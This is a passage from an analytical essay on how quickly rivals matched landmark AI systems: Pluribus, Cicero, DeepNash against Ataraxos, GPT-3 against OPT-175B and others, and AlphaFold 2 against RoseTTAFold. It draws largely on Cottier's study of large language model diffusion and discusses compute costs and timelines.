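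Researchers had less to gain from matching Pluribus. Brown and Sandholm had called six-player poker the major remaining milestone in computer poker, so a second team to reach it would earn little prestige. Sandholm has since worked on other games. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes a superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players can't see the whole board. If few research groups have published a program as strong as Pluribus, the low prestige and the value of keeping such a program secret explain that better than the lack of public code does.

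### Cicero and the problem of testing conversation

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, who take the roles of European powers before the First World War. They capture territory by forming and betraying alliances, so much of the game is private negotiation. Most earlier programs played without talking or used a simplified code language, but Meta's Cicero negotiated in ordinary English. It combined a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, trained on human games, with a planning system that chose its moves. According to *DipLLM* (2025), Meta used up to 448 GPUs to generate practice games.

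*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports that Cicero scored more than twice the human average in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026) notes that Cicero's creators claimed human-level play. They did not claim that it clearly surpassed the best players, so a rival could still have earned a lot of credit by building a system that did.

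Several groups did build new Diplomacy programs. *Richelieu* (2024) describes one based on a language model that improves through self-play, and DipLLM adapts a language model to the game with relatively little extra training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents software that lets any language model play the full game, including negotiation, without special training.

Richelieu's developers compared it with six earlier models in games between programs. These games are easier to arrange than Cicero's test against people, because finding human opponents takes much longer when every game requires hours of conversation. But they don't repeat that test, since a program that negotiates well with other programs may fail to persuade people.

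It is also unclear which part of Cicero a rival would need to match. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, people played against Cicero and marked messages they thought were deceptive. According to *Democratizing Diplomacy*, this work attributes Cicero's success mainly to strategy and less to communication. If so, a rival could match Cicero's score with good moves and mediocre negotiation, even though Cicero became famous for negotiating.

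### DeepNash and the team that overtook it

In Stratego, each of two players secretly arranges 40 pieces of various ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. Players see where the enemy's pieces stand but learn a piece's rank only when it fights. A Texas hold'em player has one of 1,326 possible two-card hands, and a program can keep a probability for each. A Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, too many for a program to keep a probability for each one.

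DeepMind's DeepNash avoided the problem by choosing moves without search. It trained only by playing against itself, for about 5.5 billion games according to The Decoder. Its algorithm, Regularised Nash Dynamics, changes the learning rule so that self-play settles close to a Nash equilibrium, when it might otherwise cycle endlessly among strategies. DeepMind described the program in a paper in mid-2022 and published it in *Science* that December. DeepMind (2022) said at the time that DeepNash had reached the all-time top three on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform. The company also released the algorithm's code.

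In July 2025 Ataraxos, a program built by university researchers, played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reported the result that November, and *Nature* published it in October 2026. Ataraxos used a fixed strategy, and Niemeijer could look for weaknesses over the three weeks of the match. On the Ataraxos team's own page, Vincent de Boer, another former champion, who had earlier helped to develop and evaluate DeepNash, calls these conditions a large handicap for the program.

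Ataraxos also played at the 2025 world championship, winning 39 games and losing 2, according to Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026). InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026) reports 38 wins in 40 games.

Ataraxos added search. A separate network estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are from how they have moved. Ataraxos uses these estimates to generate plausible arrangements, plays out each candidate move for some number of turns in each arrangement, and averages the results. chrisg777 (2025), in notes on a lecture by Sokota, writes that DeepMind didn't try this kind of search. The team also made large changes to the strategy early in training and smaller ones later, to keep self-play from cycling.

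| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Practice games | about 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 GPUs for a week, plus 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost | $3–4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Best-known result | All-time top three on Gravon | 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss against Niemeijer |

The Ataraxos team, which benefits if the gap looks large, made both cost estimates using recent prices. But a gap of at least 375 times is too big for that to explain. Newer chips and a simulator that plays millions of moves a second on GPUs account for some of it, and better training and search account for the rest.

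DeepNash's lead lasted at most about three years, from its first paper to Ataraxos's match against Niemeijer. Ataraxos may have reached DeepNash's level months earlier, since that match was a much harder test than DeepNash's top-three ranking on Gravon. Conditions were good for a rival throughout, because Stratego's rules are simple enough to program from scratch, DeepMind had released its algorithm, and nobody had yet built a program that dominated the best players.

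### What an unmatched result says about difficulty

| System | Later attempts | What remained to be won | Main obstacle to proving a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Uncertain | The full game, with all 117 heroes | The game has changed since 2019 |
| AlphaStar | TStarBot-X, ROA-Star | Play that people can't learn to exploit | It requires many games against ranked players |
| Pluribus | Uncertain, perhaps private | Poker winnings, but little prestige | The code is secret and tests against humans are noisy |
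| Cicero | Richelieu, DipLLM | Clearly superhuman play | It requires long negotiations with people |
| DeepNash | Ataraxos | Clear wins over the best players | Few, because champions agreed to play |

By early 2025, DeepNash's lead had lasted more than two years, seemingly because the achievement was difficult and repeating its training would have cost millions of dollars. Within months, a university team did better for less than $8,000, so the original training cost was a poor guide to the minimum a rival would need to spend.

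Cost is therefore more informative for Pluribus than for OpenAI Five. Computing Pluribus's blueprint cost $144, so a lack of computing power can't explain a long lead, and the explanation has to be skill, motives or testing. OpenAI Five trained for ten months, and a censored lead can't show whether a rival would have needed an enormous budget or whether a better method would have been cheap, as it was in Stratego.

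## GPT-3 and the two years to a public equivalent

When OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, several companies had a commercial reason to match it, because a company could sell the same language model for translation, answering questions and writing code. Few laboratories had much to gain from repeating a win at Dota 2 or poker. OpenAI had also published most of its method, but outside researchers still waited almost two years for a model of the same size whose weights they could obtain.

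### What OpenAI published

GPT-3 writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any earlier dense language model (one that uses all its weights for every token).

Earlier models usually needed further training on thousands of examples for each new task. GPT-3 could often learn a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. If a user typed a few English words with their French translations and then another English word, the model would give its French translation. OpenAI called this few-shot learning. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many as fitted in its input. The last score was higher than those of earlier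 models that, like GPT-3, answered from memory but had been trained specially for the test. GPT-3 did poorly on some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Brown and colleagues described their method as "relatively straightforward scaling up" of GPT-2, OpenAI's earlier model with 1.5 billion weights. They listed the number and size of GPT-3's layers, so a rival knew what to build. But OpenAI kept the weights and the training software private, and let outsiders use GPT-3 only through a paid online service.

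A rival also had to pay for the training compute. Each token takes about six operations per weight, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so the total was

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP,

or almost five times as much as OpenAI Five. The model was also too big for any one chip. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 350 gigabytes, while the V100 GPUs that OpenAI used hold 32 gigabytes each. Just storing the weights would take 11 of them, and training needs far more memory than that. Engineers had to split the network across many chips and keep them all busy, and OpenAI did not explain how it had done so. Researchers at Nvidia published a detailed guide to the problem in April 2021, along with an improved version of their free software, Megatron-LM.

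### Nine models and a strict test

The most detailed account of how others caught up is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier. He spent about 500 hours on it and consulted about 30 experts, roughly half of whom had worked on large language models. It was his first major project on AI governance, and many of its figures are his own best guesses, with ranges that often span a factor of ten. Cottier also warns on the cover sheet of his database that the data are incomplete and that the sources are not always the most reliable available.

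Cottier calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it is dense and was trained to predict text using at least 10²³ FLOP of compute, about a third of GPT-3's total. Compute is only a proxy for ability, so he also compared the models' test results where he could. He studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3, and seven met the definition.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Weights | GPT-3-like? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
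| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | Yes |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | April 2021 | 207 billion | No, too little training |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | Yes |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | Yes |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 billion | No, too small |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 billion | Yes |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | Yes |
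| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | Yes |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176 billion | Yes |

PanGu-α shows why size alone is a poor test. It had more weights than GPT-3 but trained on only about 40 billion tokens.

Cottier's stricter test for replication requires the new model to have the same architecture as the original, start from random weights, and score within 2% of it on the same benchmarks. He admits that 2% is somewhat arbitrary. Gopher performed better than GPT-3 but fails this test because it was larger. Most developers had little reason to make an exact copy when a bigger model, or one for another language, would be more useful and earn more attention. Cottier found only two serious attempts at replication, by Meta and by EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers.

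### Seven months or twenty-three

DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020. Gopher beat the best result from earlier models, including GPT-3, on 100 tasks, or 81% of those compared. DeepMind thus had a better model seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, but said nothing about Gopher for a year.

The length of GPT-3's lead depends on which of these dates one uses:

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
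|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 announced, May 2020 | Gopher finished, December 2020 | 7 months |
| GPT-3 announced, May 2020 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo announced, August 2021 | 14–15 months |
| GPT-3 announced, May 2020 | Gopher announced, December 2021 | 18–19 months |
| GPT-3 announced, May 2020 | OPT-175B released, May 2022 | 23 months |
| GPT-3 finished, about October 2019 | Gopher finished, December 2020 | About 14 months |
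| GPT-3 finished, about October 2019 | OPT-175B released, May 2022 | About 31 months |

Customers who wanted a similar model from another supplier had to wait 14 or 15 months, until the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs offered Jurassic-1-Jumbo. Korean speakers may have had an alternative slightly earlier. The internet company Naver announced a Korean model with 204 billion weights in May 2021, but Cottier is only 50% confident that it was as capable as GPT-3.

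The October 2019 date is also Cottier's guess, and he has low confidence in it. If he is right, GPT-3 had a hidden lead of seven months. An OpenAI employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had deliberately delayed the paper. Cottier thinks OpenAI could have published four months earlier than it did, and DeepMind nine months earlier. Both companies seem to have waited partly because they didn't want powerful models to spread too soon.

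### Meta's copy

Meta set out to match GPT-3 and give researchers access to the result. In *OPT* (2022), Zhang, Roller and colleagues largely followed OpenAI's published design and settings. They trained the model with Megatron-LM on 992 of Nvidia's newer A100 GPUs.

Training OPT-175B was still difficult with the published settings. Hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts over two months, and the team took more than 100 machines out of service for checks. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, sometimes rose sharply. The engineers then returned to an earlier saved copy and made smaller adjustments to the weights from there. They also tried a different training algorithm, but it soon stopped making progress, so they switched back. At its top reported speed, the cluster could have done GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP in about 25 days. *LLaMA* (2023),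 a later Meta paper, gives OPT-175B's total as 809,472 GPU-hours, or 34 days with all 992 GPUs running.

Meta then tested OPT-175B on 16 language tasks. Given an instruction but no examples, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten and did worse on three. Some of the other results were unreliable because the test sets were small. Across the 14 benchmarks that Cottier could compare, OPT-175B's accuracy averaged about 2% below GPT-3's, so it narrowly met his standard for replication.

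OPT-175B looks weaker than GPT-3 at learning from examples in the prompt, the ability that made GPT-3 famous. Zhang and colleagues report that it lagged behind when given one or more examples, although the two models scored about the same on ten of the tasks. Their tests may have differed from OpenAI's, since the team couldn't reproduce GPT-3's published result on one task even with OpenAI's own online model.

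People who used both models complained that OPT-175B was much worse than GPT-3 in practice. In replies to comments on his study, Cottier wrote that he would probably not have counted OPT-175B as a successful replication if he had started the project later. One commenter suggested that users were being unfair, because OpenAI had improved its online version of GPT-3 since 2020. Cottier thought this unlikely to explain the difference, since Meta had mostly compared OPT-175B with the original 2020 scores.

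The date when an open model first matched GPT-3 is therefore uncertain. Meta gave OPT-175B's weights only to researchers who applied for them, but Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people could qualify. BLOOM followed in July 2022 with weights that anyone could download, though it too was probably weaker than GPT-3. The best later candidate is GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu.AI announced in August 2022. Cottier thought it was probably better than GPT-3, but he relied on three benchmarks that its developers had chosen. If OPT-175B doesn't count and GLM-130B does, the wait lasted about 26 months instead of 23.

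### Why the second model cost less

Cottier estimated what OpenAI and Meta spent on computing. The ranges are his 90% intervals, meaning he thinks there is a 90% chance that each one contains the true figure.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Total, with experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
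| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The totals are less reliable than the figures for the final runs, because Cottier assumed that a project's total computing cost is about three times that of its final run, with a range of two to five. He based this assumption on his own judgement and one expert's opinion.

Meta's final run cost about a seventh as much as OpenAI's, mainly because it used better chips. Meta's A100s could each do up to 312 trillion operations a second, compared with 125 trillion for OpenAI's V100s, and the two chips cost about the same to rent when Cottier compared them. Meta also used its chips more efficiently. In his replies, Cottier cites figures of 47% of top speed for OPT-175B and 21% for GPT-3, although he isn't sure that the companies measured this in the same way. If the figures are comparable, each chip did about 147 trillion operations a second for Meta and 26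 trillion for OpenAI. This 5.6-fold difference accounts for most of the sevenfold difference in cost.

Zhang and colleagues also reported that OPT-175B had a seventh of GPT-3's carbon footprint. The difference in electricity use was smaller. *BLOOM* (2022) lists 1,287 megawatt-hours for GPT-3 and 324 for OPT-175B, a factor of four, and attributes part of the drop in emissions to cleaner power.

Rivals soon learned how to save even more. In March 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla paper gave a formula for the loss of a model with *N* weights that has trained on *D* tokens:

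*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

For GPT-3, the second term is about 0.06 and the third about 0.25, so OpenAI could have reduced the loss much more by adding data than by making the model bigger. Cottier calculated that a model with only 15 billion weights would reach the same loss if trained on 1.17 trillion tokens. That would take 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of GPT-3's compute. A smaller model also needs less engineering, because it fits on fewer chips. Two models with the same loss can still differ on particular tasks, so the smaller model might not match GPT-3 on all of them.

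### Money and skill

Cottier ranks access to compute as the biggest obstacle to matching GPT-3 and engineering expertise as the second. He estimates that computing cost 16 times as much as salaries for a typical project, with a range of 3 to 81 times. Collecting GPT-3's raw training text would have cost about $660,000, a small fraction of the computing bill. He is 85% confident that, in the two years after GPT-3's announcement, nobody publicly built a comparable model without the involvement of an AI company with more than $10 million in capital.

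Money can partly make up for a lack of skill. In Cottier's model of this tradeoff, the computing budget a team needs is

*B* = *Q* × *c* × *K* × *D* / *U*

where

- *Q* is the compute in the final run, 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3;
- *c* is the rental price of an A100 running at top speed, about $2.60 per 10¹⁸ FLOP;
- *K* is the project's total compute as a multiple of the final run;
- *D* is the share of the rental price that the team actually pays;
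- *U* is the share of top speed that it achieves.

*Q* × *c* comes to about $816,000. A leading laboratory with its own chips might pay 30% of the rental price, run them at half of top speed and use only as much compute on experiments as on the final run. *K* would then be 2 and the budget about $1 million. A less experienced team might pay 63%, reach 30% of top speed and need five times the compute of the final run in total, for a budget of about $8.6 million. Cottier thinks that with about $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it. The model doesn't account for how long the work would take or how hard it would be to hire those four people.

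By contrast, EleutherAI had experienced people but no money. Its founders wanted to replicate GPT-3, and the cloud company CoreWeave lent them GPUs for free to test its new hardware. Their model, GPT-NeoX-20B, used less than a third of GPT-3's training compute and performed clearly worse. Sid Black, its main developer, told Cottier that the team probably could have replicated GPT-3 with more GPUs from CoreWeave. After reading a draft of the study, Black put the chance that the team had the necessary talent at 40–50%. Cottier thinks this is too optimistic because a larger run would have brought problems the team had never faced, but he gives them more than a 20% chance of succeeding by February 2022 if they had had enough compute from the start.

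OpenAI's published details helped EleutherAI slightly. Cottier estimates that copying GPT-3's settings saved the team about one month (zero to three months), while having to write software that OpenAI had kept private delayed it by about two months (one to six months). He estimates that missing software delayed Meta by only two weeks.

OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 also supports the view that compute mattered most. Rivals matched it much faster than they matched GPT-3. Asked why, Cottier pointed out that Stable Diffusion, a freely available equivalent, used about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute. It also trained on A100s, which he considers up to six times as cost-effective as V100s, so the training run may have been about 36 times cheaper than GPT-3's.

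### The belief that size would pay

Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers, yet by Cottier's estimate Google took 18 months to finish PaLM, its first model that was better than GPT-3. This delay suggests that compute was not the main obstacle. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that Google clearly had the resources to build such a model before OpenAI did, but she wasn't sure it would have been a priority. Cottier concludes that Google and DeepMind had not been convinced that bigger language models would be so useful, or that the benefits of size were so predictable.

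OpenAI had evidence for this earlier than its rivals. In January 2020 its researchers published measurements showing that a language model's loss falls smoothly as its size, data and training compute increase. Many people still expected the gains to run out. In his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the writer Gwern recalls that most observers, himself included, were surprised when GPT-3 kept improving with size.

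This is why Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3 first among the things that helped rivals, ahead of donated computing power and free training software. OpenAI had tried to avoid attention by writing a dull paper and publishing no blog post with it. Web searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak for six weeks, then rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when early users of the online service posted examples of GPT-3 writing working code. Shevlane found that these were among the most popular tweets about the model.

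The evidence that this publicity changed rivals' plans is much weaker. Geoffrey Irving, who helped lead work on Gopher, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun building larger language models before GPT-3's announcement, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 brought the work at Google and DeepMind forward by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He couldn't tell whether this was because of the paper, the excitement in July or private knowledge from inside OpenAI.

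### Whether somebody else would have built it

On the in-the-air view, another laboratory would soon have built something like GPT-3 even if OpenAI had published neither the model nor its January measurements. Cottier estimates that it would have taken six months in that case, again with an interval of 1 to 18 months.

He began by asking how early GPT-3 was compared with what experts would have expected. He combined three answers:

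- The average trend in training compute pointed to a model of this size about 25 months later. He gave this a weight of 30%.
- The most compute-hungry models usually ran ahead of the average, and their trend pointed to one about two months later. He gave this 50%.
- A researcher thought that GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early. He gave this 20%.

The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months. He then reduced it to six, partly because AI companies had been taking more interest in language models since 2018 and partly because Turc hadn't found GPT-3 surprising. Both the weights and the reduction are judgement calls, and trusting the average trend a little more would add several months.

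DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after GPT-3 was announced in May 2020. If knowing about GPT-3 saved DeepMind six months, Gopher would otherwise have been ready about 13 months after the announcement, in mid-2021. OpenAI would then have been the only company with such a model for about 20 months, counting from GPT-3's probable completion in October 2019, which is much longer than the six months DeepMind saved.

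Cottier doubts that anyone built a model like GPT-3 independently. No rival announced one for a year, which is long enough to start and finish such a project after hearing the news. A laboratory close behind would probably have published within six months, even if it had needed to improve its model first to get any credit. DeepMind's early start does show that the idea had occurred to others, and Ogburn and Thomas would easily have counted two such models as simultaneous inventions.

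OpenAI's staff thought the race was closer than that. The employee who told Shevlane about the delayed paper said that holding back the finished model was nerve-racking, because OpenAI would have lost a lot if another laboratory had published first.

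## AlphaFold 2 and the groups that rebuilt it

Six months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind won a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins by a margin that astonished the contest's assessors. Its program, AlphaFold 2, took much less computing power to train than GPT-3 and learned from public experimental data. DeepMind published the method and released the program in July 2021, seven and a half months after its win was announced. A university group had by then closed part of the gap, using what DeepMind had outlined in a conference talk, but no rival is known to have matched AlphaFold 2 before its release.

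### Predicting a shape from a sequence

A protein is a chain of amino acids, each called a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Experimenters can work out the shape, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, but a single structure can take months or years. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) count about 100,000 different proteins with known structures, compared with billions whose sequence (the order of the amino acids) is known.

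The biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed by experiment in 1961 that a protein's sequence normally determines its shape, so a program should be able to predict the shape from the sequence. This is hard because a chain can take so many shapes. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) cites an estimate that a protein of 100 residues would need about 10⁵² years to fold if it tried shapes at random. Real proteins usually take milliseconds to seconds. Simulating the forces between the atoms has worked only for small proteins of about 10 to 80 residues.

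Every two years, researchers test their methods in a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not made public. Entrants receive the sequences and typically have three weeks to return their predictions, which independent assessors compare with the experimental results. Because the structures are unpublished, a program can't have learned them in training.

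CASP's main score, the global distance test total score (GDT_TS), runs from 0 to 100. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* gives its definition, which amounts to

GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

where *P*₁ is the percentage of residues whose central carbon atom lies within 1 ångström (Å) of its true position, *P*₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. If a prediction puts 50% of residues within 1 Å, 75% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and 97% within 8 Å, it scores 78.

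The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi explains the scores in a December 2020 blog post, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*. A random guess gets about 20, a prediction with roughly the right overall shape about 50, and one with an accurate overall shape about 70. Above 90, the small details are mostly right as well, and above 95 the prediction is about as accurate as an experiment.

### The contests of 2018 and 2020

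DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 and won CASP13 with AlphaFold 1. At CASP14 in 2020 it entered AlphaFold 2, a completely different program. Bouatta and colleagues give the median scores of the best entries. The last column covers only proteins with no detectable relationship to any known structure, which are the hardest to predict.

| Contest | Best entry | Median GDT_TS, all proteins | Median GDT_TS, hardest proteins |
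|---|---|---|---|
| CASP12, 2016 | Another group's | – | about 40 |
| CASP13, 2018 | AlphaFold 1 | 68.5 | 58.9 |
| CASP14, 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | 92.4 | 87 |

Each contest uses different proteins, but an easier set can't explain the jump in 2020. According to AlQuraishi, the organisers found that year's set harder than those of the previous few contests.

David Baker's group at the University of Washington came second to AlphaFold 2 at CASP14. Jumper and colleagues compare AlphaFold 2 with the next best method by the typical distance between the predicted and true positions of each residue's central carbon atom, leaving out the worst 5% of residues. The median error was 0.96 Å for AlphaFold 2 and 2.8 Å for the next best method. Across all atoms, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å.

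AlphaFold 1 won CASP13 by a smaller margin than AlphaFold 2 won CASP14. AlphaFold 1 made the best prediction for about a third of the proteins, while AlphaFold 2 did so for 88 of 97. CASP also ranks groups by adding up z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations an entry is above the average for the same protein. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives AlphaFold 1 a total of 52.8, about 1.4 times the next group's 36.6. AlphaFold 2's total was two to three times the next group's, depending on the type of protein.

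The assessors didn't know at first whose predictions they were looking at. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* recounts an online meeting in August 2020 at which one of them, Nick Grishin, said that the group had either nearly solved the folding problem or cheated somehow. AlQuraishi was equally surprised. After CASP13 he had expected the best median score to reach between 70 and 90 by 2022, and had not expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s.

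### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure

AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for proteins related to the one whose structure it is predicting, such as versions of the same protein in other species. It lines up their sequences in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row for each protein and one column for each position in the chain.

Columns that change together give a clue to the protein's shape. Suppose residues 12 and 80 are far apart in the chain but touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes residue 12 larger, the protein may stop working unless another mutation makes residue 80 smaller. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together.

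AlphaFold 1 and similar programs reduced the alignment to statistics about pairs of positions. A neural network used these statistics to predict the distance between every two residues, and a separate procedure assembled a structure to fit the distances. AlphaFold 2's network takes the alignment itself as input and produces the positions of the atoms. DeepMind could therefore train almost the whole system together, adjusting every weight to reduce the error in the final structure.

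The first part of the network, the Evoformer, works on two tables of numbers. One represents the alignment, and the other has an entry for every pair of residues, describing how they relate to each other. The Evoformer has 48 blocks, and each one updates both tables in three ways:

- It uses attention to exchange information within the alignment. Attention, which language models such as GPT-3 also rely on, calculates how much each item should influence every other item. The pair table affects the calculation, so residues that seem to be close together can influence each other more.
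- It updates the pair table from the alignment. For every two positions, it multiplies the numbers in their columns and adds up the products over all the proteins, which helps it pick up columns that change together.
- It updates each pair from other pairs that form a triangle with it. If residue A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 Å apart. The network doesn't enforce this rule, but it lets the three entries exchange information so that it can learn to make them consistent.

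The second part, the structure module, converts the tables into a 3D structure. It treats each residue as a separate rigid object with a position and an orientation. All the residues start at the same point, and the module repeatedly moves and rotates them. It can temporarily break the chain, which lets it correct one region without moving the rest of the protein. It uses invariant point attention, a form of attention whose result doesn't depend on the whole protein's position or orientation.

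DeepMind calculated the training error by lining up each predicted residue in turn with the corresponding true one and measuring how far every atom then was from its true position, with large errors capped. This method penalises a prediction that is the mirror image of the real protein, which a comparison of distances between atoms alone would miss.

AlphaFold 2 then feeds its output back into the same network up to three times, a step that DeepMind calls recycling. Four passes through 48 blocks make 192 stages. Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules to show the network's prediction at each stage. For one bacterial protein, the network found the right structure within the first few blocks, but for a difficult protein from the COVID-19 virus, it kept rearranging the parts until nearly the end.

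DeepMind also trained AlphaFold 2 on its own confident predictions. A first version, trained on experimental structures, predicted structures for 355,993 other sequences. DeepMind kept the high-confidence predictions and trained a new version from scratch, taking 75% of its examples from them and 25% from experiments. DeepMind gave the new version only part of each protein and its alignment, which made it harder for it to copy the first version's answers.

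### Whether one idea or many produced the jump

Jumper and colleagues conclude that a variety of mechanisms contributed to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. They tested this with ablations, removing or changing one component, retraining the network and measuring how much accuracy it lost. Training on confident predictions improved accuracy considerably, for example, but the network was already highly accurate when it learned only from experimental structures. If AlphaFold 2's success had depended on a single idea, rivals could have caught up quickly once they heard it.

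Some components could partly replace each other. The network has two operations for updating triangles, and it did well with either one alone but better with both. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), AlQuraishi, who had reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper for publication, was struck by how little accuracy fell without invariant point attention, the most elaborate component of the structure module, as long as recycling was kept. Invariant point attention was therefore not the main source of the gain.

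But removing a single component can make it look less important than it is, because another may compensate for its loss. When DeepMind tested two large sequence databases, removing one lowered the mean GDT_TS by 0.4 points and removing the other lowered it by 0.7, but removing both lowered it by 6.1. Ablations of the network could hide similar effects, so they are better evidence that many components mattered than of how much each contributed.

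AlQuraishi thought the paper contained enough new ideas for six or seven good papers. Other researchers had already come up with some of those ideas. He had published a program that trained all the steps from sequence to structure together, and another group had developed one at about the same time. A team at Facebook had applied attention to raw alignments, apparently in parallel with DeepMind. Others had published a form of attention that accounts for rotations, although it was too slow for whole proteins. The idea of training a network on its own predictions came from image recognition.

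These examples support the in-the-air view for the parts of AlphaFold 2, but not for the whole system. The earlier programs that went directly from sequence to structure were less accurate than conventional programs assembled by hand. DeepMind's tests also suggest that a rival with only one or two of the new parts would have gained much less than DeepMind did.

### The data that rivals still lacked

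DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on experimental structures from the public Protein Data Bank. It used only those released by 30 April 2018, so a rival starting after CASP13 could have used the same data. One of the sequence databases was custom-made, with 2.2 billion sequences in 66 million families, but it was also public, and several other CASP teams used it.

The protein structures were public, but the training set DeepMind had made from them was not, so rivals still had to turn the raw data into training examples themselves. Each protein needs its own alignment, which takes a long database search to make. According to the review *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction*, preparing the alignments for large-scale training takes millions of processor-hours. Rivals also needed an accurate program before they could produce predictions useful for training the next version.

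DeepMind's training run took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's third-generation TPUs, a small run compared with Meta's for its copy of GPT-3. The total computing was several times higher, not counting experiments and failures, because DeepMind had to train a first version before the final one and made five final versions with different settings. Still, the cost of computing alone would not have kept large companies from matching AlphaFold 2.

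### What Baker's group built from a talk

At CASP13, DeepMind had given two talks on AlphaFold 1. According to AlQuraishi, they contained enough detail for many groups to reproduce its results right away. He complained that the talk on AlphaFold 2 two years later "barely resembled a methods talk". Rivals learned the main ideas but few details of how DeepMind had made them work.

Baker's group started from that outline and built RoseTTAFold. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five things the group learned about AlphaFold 2 at the conference: it used raw alignments, relied on attention, passed information between a sequence table and a pair table, refined atom positions with a network that handled rotations, and trained all its parts together. The talk did not explain how to connect the parts,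 so the group tried many ways.

The RoseTTAFold group's first successful design had two tracks, one for each table, as in the Evoformer. It was considerably better than the program that had come second at CASP14. The group then added a third track for the positions of the residues in space. All three tracks exchange information throughout the network, whereas AlphaFold 2 works out positions only after the Evoformer has finished. In the group's tests, the three-track version was more accurate than the two-track one. RoseTTAFold is a rival design based on some of DeepMind's ideas, not a strict replication of AlphaFold 2.

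RoseTTAFold was still less accurate than AlphaFold 2 on the CASP14 proteins. Its more confident predictions (estimated accuracy above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) had an average error of 2.6 Å. AlphaFold 2's error was below 2.5 Å for three-quarters of all its CASP14 predictions, including the less confident ones. The figures aren't exactly comparable, because a few bad predictions can raise an average, but they suggest a substantial gap.

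Baek and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the gap. Their GPUs had too little memory for larger networks, they may have chosen a worse design or training objective, and DeepMind had reported using several GPUs for days on a single prediction. The last reason now looks weak, because DeepMind later found that it could skip most of the repeated calculations with little or no loss of accuracy. The program it released took about a minute on one GPU to run one version of the network on a protein of 384 residues, not counting the database search.

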